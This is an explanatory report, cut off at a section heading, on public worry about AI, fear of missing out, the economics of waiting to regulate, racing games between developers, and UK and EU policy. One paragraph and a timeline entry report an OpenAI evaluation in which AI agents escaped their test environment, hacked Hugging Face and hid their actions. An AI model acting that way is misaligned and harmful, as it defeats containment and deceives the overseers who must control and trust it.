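# Public awareness of AI risk, fear of missing out, and wait-and-see attitudes

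## Awareness, fear of missing out, waiting and collective action explained

Artificial intelligence (AI) is spreading through companies and governments at a pace most people tell pollsters is too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of US adults held this view in September 2026, while 8% found the pace too slow. IBM's *AI Investment in UKI is set to surge 67% by 2028* (2026), published three months earlier, reported the results of a survey of technology chiefs. It projected that AI spending in the UK and Ireland (UKI) would grow by two-thirds in two years, although 83% of the organisations surveyed said adoption was already outpacing their ability to govern it.

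The two findings are compatible. Most of the adults in the poll don't decide whether organizations buy AI, and a manager can wish the whole industry would slow down while buying the software her competitors have bought. Still, one might expect worry this widespread to have slowed things down more than it has. People who think about what to do next fall roughly into three camps, none of them irrational on its face. Some would wait for better evidence before making large sacrifices. Others see the greater danger in falling behind commercial or foreign rivals. A third camp would act before the danger is proven, because proof may come too late.

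### Four things that "worried about AI" can mean

Awareness means having heard of AI and its possible harms. Concern means saying in a survey that one is worried about AI. Salience is how high an issue ranks against others when people vote, spend or organise, and action is the voting, spending or organising itself. Someone can be aware of the possible harms without being concerned, or be concerned and still vote based on another issue, such as grocery prices.

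Labow's 64% measures concern but gives very little information about salience, because telling an interviewer that AI moves too fast takes no effort and doesn't require people to worry less about anything else. Even voters who put AI first need someone to vote for, and 39% of adults in the same poll trusted neither US party to handle it well.

What people are concerned about also matters. For their Associated Press article on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to a Minnesota truck driver who mainly feared for jobs, including his own. They also raise the risk of loss of control, meaning AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot stop. A third risk is misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance to commit fraud or break into computers. Unlike the other two risks, job losses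 can happen even when AI works as its buyers hoped and nobody uses it to commit a crime.

Yet all these worries can produce the same answer, "too fast", even though they call for different remedies. A slowdown means deliberately reducing the rate at which the most capable models improve, short of stopping. It would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train those models, and might allow more time to prevent loss of control. It would do little for the truck driver if the software that can replace him already exists.

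### Fear of missing out, from parties to states

Fear of missing out (FOMO) is anxiety that others are gaining from something one has not joined. *FOMO's etymology*, an online history of the word, traces the idea to a 2000 paper by Dan Herman, a marketing consultant. In 2004 Patrick McGinnis, a student at Harvard Business School, used the abbreviation in a light-hearted article about classmates who crammed nearly a dozen events into one evening. He paired it with FOBO, the fear of better options, which stopped the same students from committing to anything. FOBO never became as famous, but it resembles the urge to wait.

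Psychologists took up the subject about a decade later. In *Motivational, emotional, and behavioral correlates of fear of missing out*, Przybylski, Murayama and colleagues (2013) defined FOMO as a "pervasive apprehension that others might be having rewarding experiences" in one's absence. They drafted 32 statements and asked 1,013 people online to rate how true each was of them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). They then kept the ten statements that were most informative about people with low, medium and high FOMO. One of the ten is about feeling anxious when one doesn't know what one's friends are up to.

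The researchers then gave the ten statements to 2,079 British adults of working age. Younger people scored higher, and young men scored highest. People who felt less capable, less free or less close to others also scored higher, and FOMO statistically accounted for the link between those unmet needs and heavy use of social media. The surveys measured people only once, so the data cannot establish whether FOMO leads to heavy social media use or results from it. The average British score was 1.89, just under "slightly true of me", so strong FOMO was far from universal.

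In *The Role of Fear of Missing Out and Experience*, Gartner, Fink and Maresch (2022) applied the idea to companies. Among 514 decision-makers in small and medium-sized Austrian firms, those with more FOMO were more inclined to adopt a new manufacturing technology, though the link was weaker among those who already had experience with it. The researchers call this a bias, and the effect of experience supports their interpretation, since it suggests that people rely on fear when they lack knowledge. But some of the fear may be a response to a real threat, because a manufacturer whose rival cuts its costs may lose orders, while someone who misses a friend's party suffers no such loss. The study measured only intentions, so it doesn't show whether the firms that held back ended up worse off.

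With generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), the fear of missing out has moved further from its origins, becoming less about missing social events and more about losing a competition. *The Comparative Trap* (2026), a paper on problematic use of these tools, describes it as the fear of being "marginalised or eliminated" for failing to master them.

Something similar happens among the people who run governments. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, compared the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore and concluded that states invest more in their capacity to compete in AI when national elites perceive sharper rivalry. However, all four countries had expanded that capacity, so the comparison lacks the case that would really test the claim, a country whose leaders perceived the rivalry and did nothing.

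Some people also have an interest in spreading the fear of falling behind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whose company sells AI, told G20 governments in September 2026 that using it was "not negotiable" and likened refusing it to refusing electricity, as quoted in IANS's *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity* (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *AI Arms Race 2.0* that the story of a US–China arms race benefits American AI firms by winning them government patronage. These interests don't make the fear mistaken. FOMO about AI means adopting or building AI for fear of falling behind, whether or not that fear is justified.

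### Waiting, and the trouble with acting together

Wait-and-see means putting off a costly decision until more is known. Option value is the benefit of keeping the decision open. A hospital that delays buying a diagnostic system for a year keeps its money and learns from the mistakes of hospitals that bought early. It benefits from waiting because other hospitals went first and the system will still be for sale next year. If every hospital waits, there are no early buyers to learn from. People who would wait before acting on AI risk often count on a warning event, an incident serious enough to show a danger but not to cause a catastrophe.

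A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone would gain if all acted, but each person has a reason not to act alone. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that self-interested members of a large group will not band together to pursue a common interest, because each enjoys the result whether or not they contributed. Many earlier political thinkers had assumed that they would. Olson allowed exceptions for very small groups and for groups that can coerce their members or specially reward those who take part.

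Olson's argument applies to AI at two levels, the public and frontier developers. The worried public is very large, and a citizen who lobbies for AI rules gets the same rules as a neighbour who doesn't. There are few frontier developers, which should make cooperation easier, but whether it does depends on what each could gain by not cooperating. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* presents Olson's logic as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The current entry treats free riding as one of several kinds of collective action problem, and the difference between them is important for AI.

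### Two games between two developers

Suppose two frontier developers, A and B, must each choose whether to slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and A's payoff is listed first in each cell.

A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each side does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
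| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing earns A one more point either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each. If both had slowed, each would have gotten 3.

Trust does not help here, because A would gain a point by breaking its promise to slow even if it were certain that B would keep its own. Enforcement helps because it changes the payoffs. If a regulator catches a racing developer with probability *p* and imposes a fine *f*, slowing becomes the better choice once *p* × *f* exceeds 1. A regulator that catches half of all violations therefore needs a fine above 2.

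Two developers who face the same choice repeatedly can sometimes keep each other from racing without an outside enforcer. If each threatens to race forever once the other races, the threat can keep both at a slower pace, provided each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. This fails if the lead gained in one round is big enough to end the contest.

An assurance game is one in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do so:

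| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by copying B. If B slows, slowing earns A 4 and racing earns 3; if B races, slowing earns 0 and racing earns 2. It is therefore stable for both to slow, but also for both to race. A's choice depends on the probability *q* it assigns to B slowing. Slowing is worth 4*q* to A, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, so slowing is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. This is why cooperation in an assurance game needs trust. Inspections or visible commitments can raise *q* enough for A to slow, without anybody paying a fine. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3*q* for slowing and 1 + 3*q* for racing, so racing is better by 1 however confident A is that B will slow.

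The crucial question is whether racing alone beats slowing down together. A developer that expects a lone racer to win a lasting lead will think so. One that expects a lone racer to have a fair chance of losing control of its own system may not. If even one of the two developers has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, it will race, and the other will anticipate this and race too.

Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of frontier developers have called for a slowdown. We cannot tell from these calls alone which game the leaders believe they are in, because in both games a developer prefers a joint slowdown to a joint race but loses by slowing alone.

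### How to read a poll

Much of the evidence about AI and public opinion comes from surveys, which vary a good deal in quality. The most basic check is how researchers recruited the respondents. For a probability panel, they select people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so each person has a known chance of selection. The AP-NORC poll that Labow describes used such a panel. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, often for money, and pollsters then weight the answers to resemble the population. Przybylski and colleagues built their FOMO scale with volunteers who earned 30 cents each, more than a third of them in India. Such a sample is reasonable for testing a questionnaire but would give a poor estimate of how common FOMO is.

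The margin of error measures how far a poll's result is likely to be off because of chance in who was sampled. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults and gives a margin of 2.9 percentage points, so the 64% means roughly 61 to 67%. A pure random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.1 points, but weighting and the design of a panel usually widen it. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, a difference too small to show a lead. Margins are wider for subgroups and for the change between two polls. With two samples like this one, a shift of less than about four points could be chance. The margin does not cover errors from question wording or a skewed sample.

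The wording of a survey question can matter more than the sample size. AP-NORC's respondents could rate every government priority as extremely important, including both human control and innovation, so their answers do not show what they would give up. In IBM's *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles* (2025), 64% of 2,000 chief executives agreed that the risk of falling behind drives investment in "some technologies" before they clearly understand the value. "Some technologies" is broader than AI, so presenting this as a finding about AI would misstate the question. Only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow".

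It also matters who paid for a survey. IBM sells AI and advice on installing it. Its finding that only 25% of AI projects had delivered the expected return seems to go against its interests, although a consultancy can also sell help with disappointing projects. The advertising agency JWT reported in its 2011 and 2012 surveys that nearly three-quarters of young adults had experienced FOMO, and advised brands that they could ease the feeling or escalate it. First-year students in the study by Przybylski and colleagues averaged 2.37 out of 5. JWT's figure is more useful for selling its services, but both results may be accurate, since a person who finds the statements "slightly true" can honestly say that she has felt FOMO.

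### Timeline, November 2022 to December 2026

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, the start of a global race in generative AI according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (2024), a think-tank study.
- **March 2023:** An open letter from the Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park.
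- **May 2024:** The second summit meets in Seoul.
- **August 2024:** The European Union's AI Act enters into force, with most duties due later.
- **February 2025:** The third summit meets in Paris.
- **February 2026:** India hosts the fourth, which ends with a declaration and what Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, calls a $200 billion boost.
- **2 September 2026:** Altman and Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, press G20 ministers to embrace AI but differ on how to handle its risks, as told in Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks*.
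- **Early September 2026:** OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns that no one is prepared, weeks after a research model broke containment, by the account in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns AI Is Beating Humans at Key Tasks* (2026).
- **11 September 2026:** Cawley (2026), in *No one is prepared for the consequences*, reports Pachocki's view that AI development needs to slow down.
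- **8 October 2026:** AP-NORC publishes its poll on the pace of AI.
- **November 2026:** The United States holds midterm elections after campaigns in which data centres became an issue in major races.

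## The case for waiting for more evidence

Many people who want to wait before regulating AI accept that it could do serious harm. Their only objection is that nobody yet knows which harm, how likely it is, or which rule would prevent it. They argue that legislating today would have definite drawbacks and uncertain benefits, and that governments could choose with better information in a few years. Their position differs from the view that governments should never regulate AI, because the right evidence would end the wait.

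### What an early rule can get wrong

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave an example of rule-makers focusing on the wrong harm. Early in the twentieth century, a royal commission examined the motor car, and the most serious problem its members could identify was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. There were few cars then, and no one could have measured what mass motoring would do to city air or to the number of road deaths. A law based on the commission's findings would have dealt with dust rather than air pollution or road deaths.

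Rules written early can also become outdated. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by how risky their uses were. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing on the law's timetable, the Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs. ChatGPT appeared while they were still negotiating. Had they finished a year or two sooner, the law might have barely covered the models that now worry people most. The final Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but this threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. The drafters foresaw this and let the Commission revise the number, so the risk of outdated rules may be as much a reason to make them flexible as to delay them.

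A third worry is that regulation protects the companies it is supposed to restrain, because a large firm can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over far more sales. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, provides some evidence for this. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the sites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. The sites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the effect had faded by the end of that year, though it lasted in advertising. A rule that covered only frontier developers would spare small firms most of these costs, but it could still discourage a new company from becoming a frontier developer.

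A rule might also delay AI's benefits. British prime minister Keir Starmer's *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) opened with the story of a prison officer who had a stroke and whose doctors used AI to find the clot in time to save her life. He said that people too often miss a huge opportunity because they fear a small risk. Even critics of his government's policy accept that the opportunity is large. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), in which MPs call for new AI laws, cites an OECD estimate that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in UK labour productivity. But these benefits count against a rule only if it would block or delay them. A requirement to test the most capable general models before release probably wouldn't affect software that locates blood clots, which is a specialised medical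 tool.

### The value of keeping a decision open

Economists worked out the logic of waiting in the 1970s. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered a choice between preserving a redwood forest and logging it. A society that preserves the forest this year can still log it next year, but logging cannot be undone. If people expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, logging is justified only if its expected benefits exceed those of preservation by enough to make up for the lost choice. This holds even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry reached the same result independently in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), showing that a planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

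A new rule resembles logging to the extent that nobody can recover its costs. Companies hire compliance staff and cancel products, and a new agency's employees would like it to continue. An invented example shows how much the option to wait can be worth. Suppose a rule costs 10, and the danger it addresses has a 0.2 probability of being real. If the danger is real and nobody regulates it, the danger costs 100. Waiting reveals whether the danger is real, but if it is, society suffers some damage *d* before adopting the rule anyway.

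| | Danger is real (0.2) | Danger is not real (0.8) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never regulate** | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| **Regulate now** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Wait, then regulate if needed** | 10 + *d* | 0 | 0.2 × (10 + *d*) |

If the government could only regulate now or never, it should regulate now, because 10 is less than 20. If it can also wait, waiting is better as long as *d* is below 40. With *d* at 20, waiting costs 0.2 × 30, or 6, so the option value is 4, the amount the government saves compared with regulating now. The danger has a four in five chance of not existing, in which case a government that waited avoids paying for a rule it didn't need.

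This result depends heavily on the government learning the truth. Suppose that when the danger is real, the government notices the signal only half the time, and otherwise does nothing and suffers the full loss of 100. With *d* still at 20, the expected loss from waiting is now 0.2 × (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 100) = 13, which is worse than regulating at once. Waiting is better only if the government notices a real danger at least 72% of the time. Even if the delay did no damage (*d* = 0), the government would need to notice 56% of the time. The theory assumes that governments notice and heed such signals, but whether they do is an empirical question.

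The example also assumes the whole cost of the rule is sunk once the government adopts it. Suppose half the cost comes at the start and half later, and that the government can still learn whether the danger is real with the rule in place and repeal it if not. Regulating now then costs 5 + 0.2 × 5, or 6, and waiting wins only if *d* is below 20. A law that expires unless lawmakers renew it therefore removes much of the case for waiting, provided they would let it expire.

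### When the harm cannot be undone

In the redwood example, the cautious choice is to leave the trees standing. If releasing a powerful AI system is like logging, then by the same reasoning developers should hold back until they know more. Option value favours whichever choice people can later reverse, which isn't necessarily light regulation. Both the money spent on complying with AI regulation and the harm from the technology may be irreversible. Robert Pindyck made this point about pollution in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000). The sunk costs of a policy are a reason to delay it, while lasting environmental damage is a reason to adopt it sooner, and which reason is stronger depends on the numbers.

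In the example above, irreversible harm can raise *d*. If most of the damage happens before anyone can respond, *d* might be 90, and waiting would have an expected loss of 0.2 × 100, or 20. That is twice the loss from regulating at once and no better than never regulating. But if a government can see an irreversible harm coming and still has time to act, *d* stays small and waiting remains the better choice. The choice depends mostly on whether the government learns of the harm before the damage occurs, so people who agree that losing control of AI would be permanent can still disagree about waiting.

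Control can also become more expensive during the wait. Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology is easiest to control when it is young, but people don't yet know enough about its effects to justify controlling it. By the time they do, control has become "costly and slow" because companies and workers depend on the technology. Suppose the rule in the example costs 30 after the wait instead of 10. Waiting is then better only if *d* is below 20, half the earlier threshold.

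Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct when they turn out to be mistakes. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the dilemma, though people sometimes cite it as an argument for acting early. For AI, his approach would mean treating releases that can be reversed differently from those that can't. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the copies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in British policy. A government that otherwise prefers to wait could consistently regulate such releases, because they remove options that waiting is supposed to preserve.

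### AI as a normal technology

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the best-known recent argument for patience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change the economy over decades. They regard electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people and institutions to use it well. The last step is slow. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their factories around them.

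Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes can kill. They cite a sepsis-prediction tool that performed well in its developer's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Failures like this make institutions more careful, and slow adoption gives regulators time to see what goes wrong. In the worked example, they think *d* is small because damage builds up gradually and in public.

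They would object to the 0.2, however, because they argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability that AI will destroy humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past cases to count and no accepted theory for deriving a number. The objection is reasonable, but a government still has to decide, and it can check how much the best choice depends on the number. With *d* at 20 and a signal that the government always notices, waiting is better than regulating now for any probability below one-third. If the government notices the signal only half the time, waiting is better only below about 15%. Someone who can't tell whether the probability is 10% or 30% could therefore favour waiting, but only if they trusted the warning system.

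Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend action. They want to strengthen defences against misuse and have governments reduce their own uncertainty by funding research, requiring transparency and collecting reports of failures. These policies are useful whether or not the more alarming forecasts are right. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limiting who may build or obtain powerful models, because they think this would concentrate power in a few companies and make society more fragile if one of them failed.

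Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that individuals had taken up chatbots very quickly, sometimes at work without their employers' approval. They also argued that slow adoption by customers would not hold back an AI system that speeds up AI research, since its developer can use it internally without selling it. Later that year, members of both camps published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed on the value of transparency and of governments that understand what developers are building. They still disagree mainly about whether such systems are near.

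Events in 2026 support part of the reply. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes an internal evaluation at OpenAI during which AI agents escaped their test environment, got onto the internet, hacked the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. No hospital or bank had to adopt the model for this to happen, so slow adoption offered no protection. But it was also the kind of limited incident that advocates of waiting hope to learn from, and people did find out about it.

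### Britain: test first, regulate later

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party seemed to favour early action. Rough recalls that its manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech. But in January 2025 Starmer said, "We will test and understand AI before we regulate it," so that any rules would be proportionate and based on science. In the same speech he said that being "left behind" by others was a far bigger risk. That is a different reason to delay regulation, and further safety research would not remove it.

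The promised bill had not appeared by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given ministers powers to make regulations on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used them. Meanwhile, the government relied on existing law and on the AI Security Institute, a state body founded in 2023 that tests models before and after release. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, the minister defended this approach as pragmatic and free of unnecessary red tape, and described the institute's expertise as world-leading. The institute is important to the case for waiting because, by funding its tests, the government is gathering the information it says it needs.

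In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee applied the phrase "wait and see" to the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). All three rejected the label, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject Treasury Committee's claims on wait and see approach* (2026). They replied that existing rules cover the use of AI in finance and that they intervene in proportion to the risk. The committee also complained of slow progress in designating "critical third parties", outside suppliers that so many financial firms depend on that one supplier's failure could spread. The Treasury answered that it was still gathering evidence and expected to make designations in 2026.

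The Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), disputed the description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, writing in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly that the Bank had "invested heavily in analysing the current and future risks". This is a good answer to a charge of neglect but a weaker one to a charge of waiting, because a sensible wait-and-see policy consists of analysing a risk before deciding what to do about it. The MPs and the regulators seem to disagree more about whether existing rules are enough while the risk is being studied than about whether anyone is studying it.

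Pressure for legislation grew in the autumn. In September a government spokesperson conceded that existing rules might not always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. The committee described the current law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody coordinating them. But in October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that ministers could not agree on how far new rules should go or which risks they should cover. Their uncertainty fits the argument that it is too soon to write a good law, although a government can also stay undecided for years without learning anything.

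In November, *Guardrails for growth*, a paper by MPs, made what may be the most damaging criticism. It praised the AI Security Institute but noted that the institute depends on voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee that it will see a model before release or hear about an incident. About half of the ten gaps the paper identified concern information: access to models, independent checks on safety claims, safety evidence before release, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Filling them would place some burden on developers, but the main effect would be to make the government more likely to notice a real danger. The worked example shows how quickly waiting becomes a bad choice when that likelihood falls. A minister who sincerely wants to understand AI before regulating it therefore has a strong reason to make disclosure compulsory first.

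The government has gone some way towards this. In October it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced that MPs would examine the bill's proposed protections. Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, told MPs at the end of November that the bill does not fully deal with the challenges of AI. He wants to agree common international principles through a global pact before introducing a dedicated AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). He gave no timetable for the law but accepted that some safeguards might have to come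 before the pact.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, as quoted by Corbett (2026) in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026) reported his warning that Britain could lose access to advanced foreign models if it passed a law to slow AI down. He also rejected compulsory outside testing before release, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). Reynolds has a point about Britain's limited reach, and the MPs who want new laws agree that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models. But neither of his reasons is about a lack of evidence, since proof that a danger was real would not make foreign developers easier to regulate or Britain less dependent on them.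 Starmer's promise implied that the government would regulate AI once it understood the technology better, while Reynolds's argument could justify holding back indefinitely.

### The European Union: a law with later dates

The EU postponed parts of its existing AI law around the middle of 2026, when the Council and the Parliament adopted an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main delays apply to the requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The new dates below come from European Parliament Research.

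| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing scheme) per country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

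The regulation also simplified obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary from a European research project. But it added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on intimate deepfakes made without the person's consent. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026, so the EU was willing to act quickly where the harm was clear and the remedy fairly simple.

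The official reasons for the delay were practical. A company that follows harmonised European standards can presume that it complies with the Act, but the standards were not ready. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, while the rest were still in development. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. It is hard to defend penalising a company for breaking rules when the standards for complying with them are unfinished. But this differs from the waiting Arrow and Fisher described, because the EU was waiting for the means to apply its rules, not for evidence about whether the danger was real.

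Critics attacked the change for opposite reasons. When drafts of the wider Digital Omnibus package circulated in November 2025, more than a hundred civil-society groups and trade unions condemned it as a historic rollback of digital rights. In their view, the delay harms people such as job applicants, who must go another sixteen months without the Act's protections against badly designed hiring software. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much, objected in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU had not changed enough. She called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that Brussels had only given itself more time. If she is right, the delay has little option value, because keeping a decision open helps a government only if it is prepared to decide differently later.

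None of this postponed the main duties on frontier developers. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, although those models have no harmonised standards and, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any. It points developers to a code of practice instead. Following the code doesn't give developers the legal presumption of compliance that harmonised standards would, but the code allowed the EU to begin regulating the most capable models without waiting for the standards bodies.

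## The case for not falling behind rivals

A company or country that waits may lose customers, the best engineers or a military advantage to rivals, while the case for waiting assumes that these opportunities will still be available later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work), argues that a large prize for coming first reduces the value of waiting. It also argues that competitors may race no matter how badly failure would ruin all of them.

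Keeping up with a rival could be reasonable even when the technology is dangerous. Suppose a developer is certain that its rival will release a system with a 10% chance of destroying both companies. If the developer holds back, it faces the same 10% risk and also loses the race. Making the disaster a hundred times worse doesn't change the choice, because holding back doesn't prevent it. This reasoning assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless and that a second racer adds little to the danger. Critics of racing usually reject at least one of these assumptions.

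### What companies gain by going first

A first-mover advantage is a benefit a company gets from acting before its competitors. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery traced it to technical leads, early control of scarce resources, and customers who find it hard to switch. In AI, the scarce resources include advanced chips and the people who know how to use them.

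Technical leads often come from learning by doing. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time a factory's total output doubled. A factory that has built four times as many planes as its rival is two doublings ahead, so it needs 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the rival's labour per plane. A company that uses AI may similarly learn which tasks to give it and which mistakes to look for. A competitor that waits can buy better software later, but that experience is harder to acquire.

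Even so, going first often turns out badly. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis searched historical records for companies that had pioneered a product, including those that no longer existed. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and early market leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. Experience with AI may also go out of date quickly, since a technique for getting good answers from one model can be useless with the next. Learning by doing is therefore a better reason to run small trials early than to make large purchases early.

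### How sensible people can copy a mistake

Chief executives told IBM that the risk of falling behind drives some investment before they clearly understand its value. Investing this way can be rational if earlier buyers seem to know more.

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), Abhijit Banerjee imagined a hundred people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking A is slightly more likely to be better. Ninety-nine of them then receive private information in favour of B. The other person's information favours A, and she chooses first. The second person sees her go to A. His own information cancels out hers, so he falls back on the initial belief and goes to A too. Everyone else does the same, and B stays empty although it is almost certainly better.

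Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the same process in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). An informational cascade begins when people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy those who acted before them.

Suppose companies decide in turn whether to buy an AI tool that is equally likely to be good or useless. Each company runs a private trial that gives the right answer two times out of three. Each company can see earlier companies' decisions but not their trial results, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own trial. In the table, the tool is useless, but the first two companies' trials wrongly indicate that it is good.

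| Company | Its own trial | Evidence it can work out | Odds that the tool is good | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Good | One good trial | 2 to 1 | Buys |
| **2** | Good | Two good trials | 4 to 1 | Buys |
| **3** | Bad | Two good trials, one bad | 2 to 1 | Buys |
| **4** | Bad | Two good trials, one bad | 2 to 1 | Buys |

Company 4 learns nothing from company 3's purchase, because company 3 would have bought the tool whatever its trial showed. Every later company is in the same position, so a hundred purchases may provide no more evidence than the first two.

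When the tool is useless, the first two trials are both misleading with probability 1/9 and both correct with probability 4/9. Otherwise they disagree, and the third company is in the same position as the first. The chance that everyone ends up buying is therefore 1/9 ÷ (1/9 + 4/9), or 20%. So a late company that copies is right 80% of the time, compared with 67% if it relied on its own trial. Copying is reasonable for each company, but it wastes their combined knowledge. If a hundred companies published their trials, the majority result would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

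Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch stressed that cascades are fragile. Here, one published bad result, even if no more reliable than a company's own trial, would be enough to make the next company follow its own evidence again. A cascade can also keep companies from adopting a good tool. If the first two trials go badly, every company may hold off, each assuming the others have good reason to be cautious.

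Managers may also copy each other to protect their careers. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein assumed that able managers tend to receive similar information, because it reflects the truth, while poor managers receive noise. A manager therefore looks less competent if she fails alone than if she makes the same mistake as everyone else, which can be put down to bad luck. As a result, she may follow the others even when she has good evidence that they are wrong. Publishing trial results would help less here than in a cascade, because she already has the evidence. To change her incentives, her employers would have to judge her reasons as well as her results.

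### The argument about China

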